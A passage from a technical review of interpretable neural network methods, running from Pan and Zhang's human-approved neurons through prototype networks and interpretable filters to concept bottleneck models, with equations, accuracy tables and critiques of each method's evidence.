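The differences in accuracy are negligible. MNIST has 3,145 test images of the digits 1, 4 and 7, so 0.001 corresponds to about three images if the experiment used them all. For networks this small, the user's choices didn't measurably reduce accuracy, although the networks differ more on images altered to fool them. The networks aren't especially accurate. A larger network, the LeNet-5 variant that Yadav and Bottou tested, made about half as many mistakes on MNIST.

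Pan and Zhang's main example is a blue "1", which the network recognises from its blue neuron and its vertical-line neuron. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the blue neuron adds 5 to each of the three blue classes' scores, and the vertical-line neuron adds 5 to each of the three "1" classes' scores. "Blue 1" then scores 10, the four classes that share its colour or digit score 5, and the other four score 0. Softmax gives "blue 1" a probability of 0.97. Removing the blue neuron leaves the three "1" classes tied and lowers that probability to 0.33. Removing the vertical-line neuron instead has the same effect, because the three blue classes are then tied.

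Pan and Zhang use the connection weights to display how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct class. Such contributions add up exactly for scores but not for probabilities, which also depend on the other classes' scores. For example, a neuron that added 5 to all nine scores would seem to contribute a lot but would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The example also leaves out the position of the strokes. A 4 and a 7 both have a horizontal stroke and a more or less vertical one, so to tell them apart the network has to use the position of the horizontal stroke, which is at the top of a 7 and lower down in a 4. The output layer can do this because it has a separate weight for every neuron, position and class. If the filters stay within the edges of the image (no padding), each feature map has 6 by 6 values after pooling, which makes 5 × 36 × 9 = 1,620 weights, not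 counting biases. Someone who knows what all five neurons detect still has to work through these weights to find out how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 7.

The names of the colour neurons may also be misleading, because their feature maps preserve position. The digits are on a black background, so a neuron for blue responds wherever there is a blue stroke, and its feature map is a coarse picture of the digit. The output layer could identify the digit from that picture and make little use of the two line neurons. "Blue" would then accurately describe what the neuron responds to, but not what the network uses it for. This would be a case of concept leakage, which Marconato and colleagues described for shape and size. Switching off the line neurons would show how much the network depends on them, but Pan and Zhang don't report such a test.

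### Plain MNIST

The network for all ten digits has two hidden layers, with 10 and 20 neurons. Pan and Zhang have no list of ground-truth patterns for this dataset, so they show the feature maps of selected neurons. In the first layer, one neuron responds to horizontal lines and another to lines tilted by 45 degrees. The second layer has neurons for lines and for more complex patterns. These include the corner "∠", which they find in 2, 4 and 5, and a rounded stroke, which they find in 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The list for the rounded stroke leaves out 0, which also has one, so either the list is incomplete or the neuron responds to something narrower than its description suggests.

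The network recognises a "2" mainly from three second-layer neurons, which detect its bottom-left corner, horizontal line and tilted line. Each second-layer neuron has a map of 4 by 4 values, again assuming no padding. The bottom-left value depends on the 16 by 16 pixels in that corner of the image. When the corner neuron ("∠") responds there, the weight from that value to the class "2" raises the score for "2". In a 4 the corner is usually higher up, so the neuron's response affects the scores through different weights.

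This is a sensible way to recognise a 2, and the example is probably the best in the paper. But it shows only the neurons that contribute most, and Pan and Zhang don't say how much of the score those neurons account for. The output layer has 20 × 16 × 10 = 3,200 weights, or 320 per class. Another 5,000 weights connect the two hidden layers, 250 for each second-layer neuron. ReLU sets many values to zero, so only some of these weights matter for any one image, but Pan and Zhang don't report how many values are active.

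### How much the person contributed

The coloured digits are the more convincing experiment, because Pan and Zhang show every neuron and stated beforehand which patterns they expected. But they gave the network exactly five neurons for five expected patterns, which probably made the result easier to get, since no spare neurons could learn anything else. Anyone working with an unfamiliar dataset won't know how many patterns to expect. Repeating the experiment with four or eight neurons would have shown whether the method still works when the number of neurons doesn't match the number of patterns.

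It is also unclear whether the network needed a person. A network trained with only the sparsity term might learn the same five detectors, because colour and digit vary independently in this dataset and separating them is an efficient way to sort the images into nine classes. Pan and Zhang trained such a network but show none of its feature maps. They also don't report how many neurons the user rejected or how many rounds the training took. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can end with readable neurons, but not that the approvals made them readable.

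The evidence from plain MNIST is weaker. The text describes six of the 30 neurons, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 30 the user approved. Since the loop can stop early, the network may not be completely interpretable even by the user's own judgement.

The paper doesn't give the number of users, who they were, or how often two people would agree, and the algorithm refers only to "a user". It also doesn't score how well any neuron matches its pattern, so readers have to judge from a few feature maps. The coloured digits would have made a score easy to calculate. A program set each digit's colour, so those colours could have been used to check whether the red neuron stays inactive on every green and blue digit in the test set.

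Later research suggests that users may not agree with each other. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science students to mark concepts that an image classifier shouldn't rely on, with two students judging each trained network. When the concepts were shown as image patches, average agreement was 97.9 per cent for a classifier of birds and 82.4 per cent for one of cats and dogs. When they were shown as words, it was only 51.4 and 44.8 per cent. If agreement means the share of concepts on which both students gave the same answer, the figures for words are about what coin tosses would produce. The students judged whether a concept was relevant to the task, whereas Pan and Zhang's user judged whether a neuron had a meaning, so the results don't apply directly to Pan and Zhang's method. They do suggest, however,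 that one user's approval is weak evidence that a neuron has a recognisable meaning.

### Earlier methods that froze neurons

Researchers were freezing neurons one at a time long before this, originally to make training faster. In 1989, Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, argued that networks learned slowly because all the neurons changed at once, so that each had to adapt to a moving target. Their method starts without any hidden neurons. It trains a pool of candidates from different random weights, each to maximise

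$$S = \sum_o \Big| \sum_p (V_p - \bar{V})(E_{p,o} - \bar{E}_o) \Big| ,$$

where $V_p$ is the candidate's value on example $p$, $E_{p,o}$ is the error that remains at output $o$, and the bars mark averages. The best candidate joins the network, its incoming weights never change again, and the search for the next one begins. On a standard problem with two interlocking spirals, this took about 1,700 passes through the data, compared with 20,000 for ordinary training.

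The score $S$ has the same role as Pan and Zhang's user, but it selects neurons by how useful they are, regardless of whether they are readable. Fahlman and Lebiere even mention that a neuron can serve two purposes if its value rises with the error at one output and falls with the error at another.

Wu and Magdon-Ismail (2016), in *Node-By-Node Greedy Deep Learning for Interpretable Features*, used a similar method to get readable neurons. They suspected that when all the neurons in a layer learn together, several patterns can get mixed in one neuron while other neurons compensate. So they trained each neuron separately on its own part of the data, in one version on images of a single class. To limit overlap, they trained it on the sum

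$$O_B = A \cdot O_{(1:i-1)} + O_i ,$$

where $O_{(1:i-1)}$ is the combined output of the earlier neurons, $O_i$ is the output of the new one, and $A$ is an "amnesia factor". With $A$ = 0, each neuron learns as if the others didn't exist and may repeat what they do. With $A$ = 1, it only has to add what is missing. On a set of handwritten digits, the share of correct answers was 0.915 for $A$ = 0, 0.934 for $A$ = 0.4 and 0.923 for $A$ = 1. Some pressure to be different helped, but too much did harm, which is a good reason to keep a term like $\mathcal{L}_c$ small.

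In their main comparison, the two versions of the method scored 0.931 and 0.923, against 0.933 and 0.939 for training layer by layer. They judged readability by looking at the weights, many of which resembled whole digits. A neuron that looks like a 3 is recognisable, but it explains less than a set of strokes would. The images show the weights before a last round of training that adjusts them all together, but the scores were measured after it, so the neurons in the final network may differ somewhat from those pictured. Pan and Zhang avoid this problem by keeping approved neurons frozen.

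Earlier work had also asked people to accept or reject features. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, built a system that looks for a visual property that would separate the classes it confuses. It shows the user 45 images, arranged from one extreme of the property to the other, and asks for a name. The user might answer "cloudiness" or reject the property as unnameable. The system adds named properties to its vocabulary and retrains the classifier.

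Unlike Pan and Zhang's loop, this system learns from the user's answers. It builds a statistical model of the properties that the user was able to name and proposes only candidates that resemble them, which avoids many pointless questions. The paper's supplement also lists the names that 20 people gave for each example, so readers can see how far they agree. But the properties form a single layer on top of hand-designed image measurements, such as colour. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) instead worked with tables of data and had users say which columns belong to a concept. They tested this approach with simulated users. Pan and Zhang added the step of asking about every hidden layer, beginning with the pixels.

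### Later ways for people to steer training

More recent systems use larger networks but ask people about only one layer, usually near the output. In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025), people see a two-dimensional plot of how a layer arranges the images and, instead of judging neurons, drag points or whole classes to where they think these belong. An extra loss term then pulls the network towards the new arrangement. With 14 participants, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, rose by up to 1.6 percentage points, to 87.3 per cent. Participants disagreed about what would help, with some moving similar classes apart and others moving them together. Geissler and colleagues warn that people may impose their own assumptions on the network, which is also a risk when a user approves neurons.

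The procedure most similar to Pan and Zhang's is part of Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*. The paper deals with ResNet-50 classifiers that rely on the wrong things, such as the background when they should recognise birds. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer, people see the three image patches that activate it most and answer whether each patch is on the bird. The method then deletes neurons with mostly "no" answers and retrains the output layer, a step that Pan and Zhang's algorithm lacks.

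For the bird classifier, it removed 1,034 neurons, about half of the total, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 28 to 69 per cent. For a classifier of smiles that had learned to rely on hair colour, it removed 1,871 neurons, and accuracy on the hardest combination rose from 33 to 70 per cent. It hardly helped with nine classes of everyday objects and animals. Lee and colleagues say this is because a pattern can be irrelevant to one class and important for another. Approval on this scale also takes a lot of human effort, and they collected answers from 5,893 people across the whole project. Relevance is a much lower standard than readability, because a neuron that responds to both beaks and feet would pass as relevant.

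Retraining on the same images may also bring back a rejected pattern. In the study by Enouen and Galhotra, users removed concepts such as "forest" and "tree" from the evidence for land birds. Ordinary retraining replaced them with "bamboo", because most land birds in the training images still had land behind them. For one type of network, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 71.9 to 74.4 per cent after the removal, then fell to 72.5 per cent after retraining. Pan and Zhang's loop has the same weakness, because $\mathcal{L}_c$ discourages copies of approved neurons but not the return of rejected ones.

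Enouen and Galhotra solve this by using the person's rejections. They measure how strongly each training image shows the rejected concepts, and give more weight to images in which these concepts point to the wrong class, such as a water bird in a forest. To calculate the weights, they shuffle the class labels and train a small model to tell shuffled pairs of concepts and labels from real ones. An image gets a high weight if its pair looks shuffled to this model. They also paste rejected patterns into other images, so that the patterns no longer predict the class. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the hardest group to 79.4 per cent.

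Users also need to know what a rejection will cost. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, provide this for networks that compare an image with prototypes, which are learned examples of image parts. They keep everything fixed except the weights $w$ of the output layer, and describe all the choices of $w$ that classify the training images almost as well as the best choice $w^*$. These approximately satisfy

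$$(w - w^*)^{T} H\,(w - w^*) \le 2\big(\theta - \ell(w^*)\big) ,$$

where $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest possible loss, $\theta$ is the highest loss that the user will accept, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The solutions fill an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which cuts the ellipsoid with a plane. Any point on the cut is a network that works about as well without that prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, there is no such network, and the program warns the user.

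Donnelly and colleagues also let each prototype count only in favour of its own class. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, this leaves 2,000 output weights instead of 400,000. A similar restriction might have made Pan and Zhang's 3,200 weights easier to follow, though strokes couldn't each be assigned to a single class because several digits share them.

In a test, 31 people with no special training removed an average of 81 prototypes each that detected coloured squares the experimenters had added to the training images. The program took about two minutes of computing time per person, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method based on retraining, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In a classifier of skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues removed nine prototypes that looked irrelevant or redundant, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The program warned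 them not to remove a tenth, which also seemed irrelevant. When they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9 per cent.

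## Training neurons towards one pattern without concept labels

Asking a person about every neuron is slow, and a "no" gives little guidance on how to improve the neuron. Several groups have instead built the preference for one pattern into the network's loss or structure, so that training needs only class labels. People don't have to name the patterns in advance, as they do for a concept bottleneck (a layer trained on labelled concepts), or judge neurons during training. But a computer can't measure whether a person would recognise a pattern. Each method therefore uses a measurable substitute, such as whether a neuron responds in only one place, which limits how readable the neurons can be.

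### One object part in one place

A neuron in a late layer may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each neuron to respond to one part of one kind of animal. They used a single peak in the neuron's feature map as a proxy for a single part. A neuron for cats' heads should have one peak, wherever the head is, and an empty map if there is no cat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) repeated the method with more tests in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*.

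The loss compares each feature map with a set of templates. For a map of $n$ by $n$ values there are $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position $\mu$ where the part could be. The template's value at position $(i,j)$ is

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\!\Big(1 - \beta\,\frac{d}{n},\; -1\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from $(i,j)$ to $\mu$, $\tau$ is a small positive constant and $\beta$ is about 4. One more template, with −τ everywhere, stands for images without the part. To measure how well a map fits a template, the program multiplies them value by value and adds up the products.

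On an 8 by 8 map, a positive template has the value τ at its centre, τ/2 one step away, 0 at two steps and −τ at four or more steps. A map with a single peak of 6 at the centre has a fit of 6τ. A second peak of 6, five steps away, subtracts 6τ and reduces the fit to zero. The map of a neuron that responds to both head and leg therefore fits every template badly.

The loss for a neuron is the negative mutual information between its maps $x$ and the templates $T$:

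$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\sum_{T} p(T) \sum_{x} p(x \mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)} .$$

Here $p(x \mid T)$ grows exponentially with the fit. Mutual information measures how much a map reveals about which template applies, so it is high when each map clearly matches one template. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss can also be written as

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)\, H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid X = x),$$

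where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(\mathbf{T})$ is a constant. The category term, $H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X})$, is the uncertainty about whether the image shows the neuron's own category. If the map leaves the odds even, this entropy is 0.69, and if it makes them 99 to 1, it is 0.06. The location term, on the right, is the uncertainty about where the part is. Two equally good positions give 0.69 and a single clear one gives nearly zero. The program assigns each neuron to whichever category excites it most.

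The network also contains a mask, which finds the highest value in each map, multiplies the map by the template for that position and sets negative results to zero. On a map of 14 by 14 values, the usual size for this layer of VGG-16 (a standard network design from 2014), at most 25 of the 196 positions keep a non-zero value. The mask operates during both training and testing, so later layers never receive responses from positions far from the highest value.

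Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of four network designs and to one extra layer that they added above it, so each network has two readable layers. The layers below start from ordinary training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the method does not apply its loss to them directly.

The researchers tested the neurons on photographs of animals in which people had outlined the body parts. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its responses were in the top 0.5 per cent and calculated the overlap score (IoU) between those regions and each part. A neuron matched a part in an image if the score was above 0.2. Its part score is the share of images in which it matched its best part. The table gives the average part scores for networks that distinguish six kinds of animal, along with the networks' accuracy.

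| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, new method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.723 | 0.897 | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| VGG-M | 0.502 | 0.734 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.435 | 0.601 | 78.2% | 86.1% |

These networks became more readable and more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that neurons that settle on clear parts early make the rest of training easier. The extra layer could also explain some of the accuracy gain, because the ordinary networks in the comparison apparently lacked it. But when the networks only had to distinguish one kind of animal from random images, the new method reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

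The part score is fairly lenient. Two regions of equal size reach an overlap score of 0.2 if they share a third of their area, and the parts were large. Birds had only four: head, torso, legs and tail. The score also counts only the best-matching part, so a neuron that often matches the torso as well as the head doesn't get a lower score.

The 2019 paper tested the mask with and without the loss, so their effects can be separated. One test measures how much the distance between a neuron's peak and landmarks such as the head varies from image to image, as a share of the image's diagonal. For VGG-16 with an ordinary extra layer, the variation was 0.125. It fell to 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with the mask and loss together. The other three designs gave similar results, so the mask accounts for nearly all of the improvement on this measure. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the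 loss helped in the lower of the two layers.

The loss has a clearer effect on neurons' responses before masking. In VGG-16, it raised the share of a neuron's activity inside the region the mask keeps from 37 to 57 per cent, and in VGG-S from 22 to 41 per cent. Even with the loss, roughly half of the activity was elsewhere in the image. That activity doesn't reach later layers, so it is fair to describe a neuron by what remains, but the mask does much to make its feature map clean.

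The neurons also became better at detecting their category. Zhang and colleagues used single neurons to tell birds from random images, choosing the threshold that gave the best accuracy. For VGG-16, average accuracy rose from 72.1 to 82.4 per cent. A typical neuron therefore still misclassified about one image in six, so it was far from being active if and only if a particular bird part was present.

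Zhang and colleagues named some of the neurons by hand. In the horse classifier, 75 per cent of these neurons represented the torso. In the cat classifier, 56 per cent represented the eyes and 33 per cent the nose and mouth. Because so many neurons represent the same part, these networks do not meet Rudin and colleagues' standard of one neuron per concept. Some neurons respond to regions that have no name, such as the joint between the torso and the tail.

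The method assumes that each image contains one object and that no two categories share a part, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need different neurons. It also treats anything that repeats within an image as texture rather than a part. These assumptions suit animals better than digits. A neuron for horizontal strokes, which occur in 2, 4, 5 and 7, would have a high loss because it responds to several classes.

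Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks "to simplify the story". In a residual network, a skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so each feature map is a sum of contributions from many blocks. Even if one filter responds only to heads, other filters add their own patterns to the same map. The exclusion matters because residual networks were already very common in 2017, and ResNet-50 and many later classifiers have skip connections.

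### One prototype for each image patch

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a classifier whose last convolutional layer consists of prototypes. In its toy example, children are happy if a picture contains the sun or a dog. A network trained only to recognise "happy" could use a single neuron for both, because the class labels don't require it to separate them.

PIP-Net instead learns which patches look alike. At each position, a softmax across all the neurons turns their values into shares that add up to 1, so that ideally one neuron has the whole patch. The program then alters an image in two ways that leave its content recognisable, for instance by changing the colours slightly, and compares the shares $z'$ and $z''$ for each of the $HW$ patches:

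$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\big(z'_{h,w} \cdot z''_{h,w}\big) .$$

A patch adds 0 to the loss if both versions assign it entirely to the same neuron, and 0.69 if both split it evenly between the same two neurons. The loss would also be 0 if every patch in every image were assigned to one neuron, so another term requires each neuron to respond at least once in each batch of training images. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' highest values. The weights cannot be negative, and most are zero.

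Nauta and colleagues tested the neurons on photographs of 200 bird species in which people had marked the centres of body parts. For each neuron, they took the ten patches with the strongest response and calculated the percentage that contained the same part. The average was 92 per cent when the underlying network was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, but only 63 per cent when it was ResNet-50. On a more varied set of 158 classes, PIP-Net's accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for an ordinary ConvNeXt. Only PIP-Net's last convolutional layer and output layer are readable.

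In an outside test, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) found PIP-Net the most interpretable of three models. But across the whole test set, rather than just the top ten patches, its neurons tended to cover several body parts, as did those of the other models. The test used ResNet-50 with maps of 7 by 7 values instead of 28 by 28, so each value covered a larger piece of the bird. Because of this difference, the result doesn't refute the 92 per cent for ConvNeXt, but it suggests that ten patches are too few to judge a neuron by.

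Mixed neurons also occur with ConvNeXt. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) shows one that responds to both throats and heads, in different colours. The paper's program looks for neurons whose most strongly activating image patches form separate groups. A user can then sort some of these patches into two concepts. The program copies the neuron and trains each copy on one concept, leaving the other neurons' filters unchanged.

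### Maps that belong to a class

A network from March 2026 makes use of the skip connections that Zhang and colleagues avoided. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, point out that the tenth map in one layer usually has nothing to do with the tenth map in the next, because each filter mixes all the maps below it. Their Feature-Align CNN tries to keep the maps in the same order from the first layer to the last. Its "dampened" skip connection computes layer $L$ as

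$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big),$$

where $F$ is an ordinary convolutional block and tanh squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1. Apart from the ReLU, this makes $X_L$ the plain average of the contributions from layers 1 to $L$. An ordinary skip connection puts no limit on the size of a contribution, so a single block can overwrite everything before it.

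The last layer's maps are divided equally among the classes, and no output layer with learned weights follows them. With 600 maps and 100 classes, each class has six maps, and its score is the average of all the values in them.

One of the two theorems Farvardin and Chapman prove concerns Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heatmaps. Grad-CAM weights each of the last layer's maps by how strongly the class score depends on it, then adds them up. In this network, the score depends equally on the class's own maps and not at all on the others, so the heatmap is the average of the class's maps (up to a constant factor). This result follows directly from the design. It guarantees that the heatmap shows what the score consists of, a guarantee most heatmaps lack. But the heatmap still shows only where the evidence is, so Rudin's example of the husky and the flute applies here too.

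The other theorem limits how fast the maps can change. If one shrinks all maps to the same size and multiplies those of layer $L$ by $L/N$, where $N$ is the number of layers, no value changes by more than $1/N$ from one layer to the next. With 24 layers, the limit is about 0.04.

This limit is weaker than it sounds, especially in the early layers. The rescaled values in layer 1 can't exceed 1/24, so the limit allows them to change completely. Before rescaling, a value close to 1 in layer 1 can fall almost to 0 in layer 2, whereas a value close to 1 in layer 23 can fall only to about 0.92 in layer 24. Small changes also add up, so a map could respond to grass in layer 6 and to beaks in layer 20 without breaking the limit. The theorem also doesn't connect the maps to the pixels, because it defines the rescaled values for layer 0 as zero.

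Farvardin and Chapman's own example shows such a drift. In a photograph of a stork, the average of the "stork" maps responds to the grassy background in the early layers. The response to the grass fades after layer 9, and in the last layer the head and upper leg stand out. Farvardin and Chapman plausibly interpret this as a sign of how many layers the network needs to tell a stork from its surroundings.

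Assigning a map to a class doesn't make it respond to a single pattern. Training only requires the six stork maps to be high on average when there is a stork, so one map could respond to heads, legs and grass together, or all six could be copies of each other. Farvardin and Chapman plot averages over a class's maps and don't test whether any single map has a consistent meaning. The arrangement produces high class selectivity, which a neuron can have without being readable. It also discourages some readable neurons, because a neuron for long legs can't count towards both "stork" and "flamingo".

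The network achieves good accuracy. The table compares it with ResNet-18 trained by the same simple procedure, and with the better of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained by the standard procedure. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Feature-Align CNN | ResNet-18, same training | Best ResNet, standard training |
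|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 81.8% | 77.7% | 83.4% |

The accuracy loss is therefore between one and two percentage points. Replacing the class-based head with an ordinary output layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 77.5 per cent, so the restriction seems to have helped on that dataset.

The only numerical test of the maps measures how well they locate evidence for a class. Farvardin and Chapman removed pixels in an order set by the maps and recorded the accuracy. (They write that they removed the most important pixels first, but their results only make sense if they began with the least important.) The maps did much better than random removal. Two slower methods, which repeatedly cover up parts of the image, did better still when up to a fifth of the pixels were gone. The maps could do well on this test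 however many patterns each one mixed together.

### A separate group of neurons for each category

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by the visual system, where neurons respond to increasingly abstract things and learn from local signals. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how every weight should change. In the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer instead has its own training objective, which is to be active for "positive" inputs and quiet for "negative" ones.

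Tang and colleagues measure a layer's activity, called its goodness, as the average squared value of its $M$ active neurons, $G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m h_m^2$. The loss for the layer, averaged over many inputs, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(G(x_{pos}) - \theta_{pos}\big) - \log\sigma\big(\theta_{neg} - G(x_{neg})\big),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the θs are thresholds. A positive input is the sum of two images' representations from the same broad category, such as two breeds of dog. A negative input is the sum of two from different categories.

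Each category has its own group of neurons in every layer, and the groups share no weights. Tang and colleagues call this class-specific routing. They argue that a group which never receives images from other categories can't learn what separates dogs from vehicles, so it has to learn differences among dogs. Their loss doesn't quite fit this argument, because every negative input contains an image from another category. The "dog" group does receive vehicles, mixed with dogs, and its loss falls when it learns to distinguish these mixtures from pairs of dogs. Goodness is also averaged over the group, so it would be just as high if every neuron responded to the same thing or if each responded to several. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee readable neurons, and their readability has to be shown by experiment.

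They also examined only a three-layer module on top of CLIP, a large network trained to match images with captions, rather than a complete classifier. The module's input is the list of numbers that CLIP computes from an image's pixels. Even if every neuron in the module were perfectly clear, nobody could follow the path from the pixels to those neurons, because nearly all of it runs through CLIP.

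Tang and colleagues chose neurons for testing by finding the 20 images that activated each neuron most and calculating how similar CLIP's representations of those images were. They kept the neurons with the most similar images. They say they selected the top 20 neurons per layer, which would make 120 for three layers and two datasets, but they report results for 430 and don't explain the difference.

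A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote a caption for each of the 20 images and then a sentence describing what they had in common. The same model and a second one, Gemini-3-Flash, read the captions and judged whether the sentence applied to each image. GPT-5.4-mini judged that it applied in 82.9 per cent of cases and Gemini-3-Flash in 82.4 per cent, or between 16 and 17 images out of 20. The two models agreed 91 per cent of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69.

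These scores probably overstate how interpretable the neurons are. The selection kept neurons whose top images were already alike, so one sentence was likely to fit them. The judges scored the sentence on the same 20 images it was based on, so they would have missed a second pattern that appeared only in other images. There is also no comparison with unselected neurons, or with the 20 images most similar to a random photograph, which might score just as well. The agreement between the judges shows that the scoring is fairly consistent, but both worked from captions written by one of them.

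Tang and colleagues also report that the neurons become more abstract with depth. One in the first layer responds to eggnog, one in the second to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, and one in the third to images with water in the background. The water neuron is interesting if the finding holds up. They describe the second-layer neuron's images as things that fasten or link, but this may make the neuron seem more unified than it is, since it could also be described as responding to five separate kinds of object.

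For accuracy, Tang and colleagues trained separate networks from scratch with the same algorithm.

| Dataset | Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 87.9% |
| STL-10 | 68.4% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The method scored slightly higher than the earlier forward-forward methods that Tang and colleagues list for comparison, and its accuracy on MNIST equals that of Pan and Zhang's network. It loses a lot of accuracy on photographs. Tang and colleagues don't report how readable the neurons in these networks are, so they haven't shown that any one network is both readable and accurate.

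### What each method means by "one pattern"

| Method | Substitute for "one pattern" | Who or what checked the neurons | Layers meant to be readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable filters | One peak per image, for one category | Body parts outlined by people; names given by the researchers | Two, near the output |
| PIP-Net | The same neuron for two versions of a patch | Body parts marked by people | Last convolutional layer and output layer |
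| Feature-Align CNN | One class for each group of maps | A proof about heatmaps and a pixel-removal test; no check of single neurons | All 24 |
| Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward | One broad category for each group of neurons | Two language models | Three, on top of CLIP |

PIP-Net's substitute for concept labels is the closest to what a person would mean by a pattern, because it depends on how patches look and not only on their class. It is also the only one of the four that clearly allows different classes to share a neuron. In both PIP-Net and Feature-Align CNN, a reader can see exactly how the last layer's neurons produce the class scores, by addition or averaging. In the networks with interpretable filters, ordinary fully connected layers follow the interpretable ones, and Zhang and colleagues needed a separate explanation method to estimate how much each part contributed.

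Pan and Zhang's coloured digits show how these substitutes fall short of the original aim. Their five neurons detect colours and strokes that each occur in several classes, so the category term in Zhang and colleagues' loss would penalise all five. Feature-Align CNN and the forward-forward method would need a separate copy of each neuron for every class. PIP-Net would let classes share neurons, but its softmax makes the neurons' outputs for each patch sum to one. The neuron for blue and the neuron for vertical lines therefore can't both respond fully to a blue vertical stroke, and training would favour a single neuron for "blue vertical stroke".

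## Training neurons on labelled concepts

If people name the patterns first, the loss can compare each neuron with labels that record whether its pattern is present, so training needs no substitute such as a single peak. Researchers tried this on faces and animals in 2009, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a simple method for modern networks. The method gives one layer exactly one neuron per concept and trains each neuron to match its label. The later layers compute the class from these neurons' values alone. Only the training images need concept labels, because the network predicts the concepts in new images.

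### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. The other dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays, which the network grades from 0 to 3 for arthritis severity. Radiologists supplied its ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

Let $g$ be the part of the network that computes the concept values $\hat{c}$ from the image, and $f$ the part that computes the answer from $\hat{c}$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

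- Independent: $g$ learns to predict the concept labels, while $f$ learns to predict the answer from the true labels. At test time, $f$ receives $g$'s predictions instead.
- Sequential: $g$ learns first and then stays fixed, and $f$ learns from $g$'s predictions.
- Joint: both parts learn together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(\hat{c}_j,\, c_j\big),$$

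where $y$ is the correct answer, $c_j$ is the label for concept $j$, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

| Training | X-rays: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but reduced it by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the birds. The concept neurons for birds were wrong about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when Koh and colleagues tried to read the same concepts out of an ordinary network after training. They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds and, after training, changed which background went with which species. With the changed backgrounds, the ordinary network misclassified 63 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48 per cent.

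A user can also overwrite a concept value, and $f$ then recalculates the answer. If a flaw in the X-ray produces a high value for bone spurs, a radiologist can set that value to zero and see whether the grade changes. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten values with the radiologists' own reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections worked best after independent training, where $f$ had learned from true labels. In a joint network with a very small λ, they slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues took all the corrections from the datasets' labels, so real users, who make mistakes, would probably gain less.

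### Concept whitening

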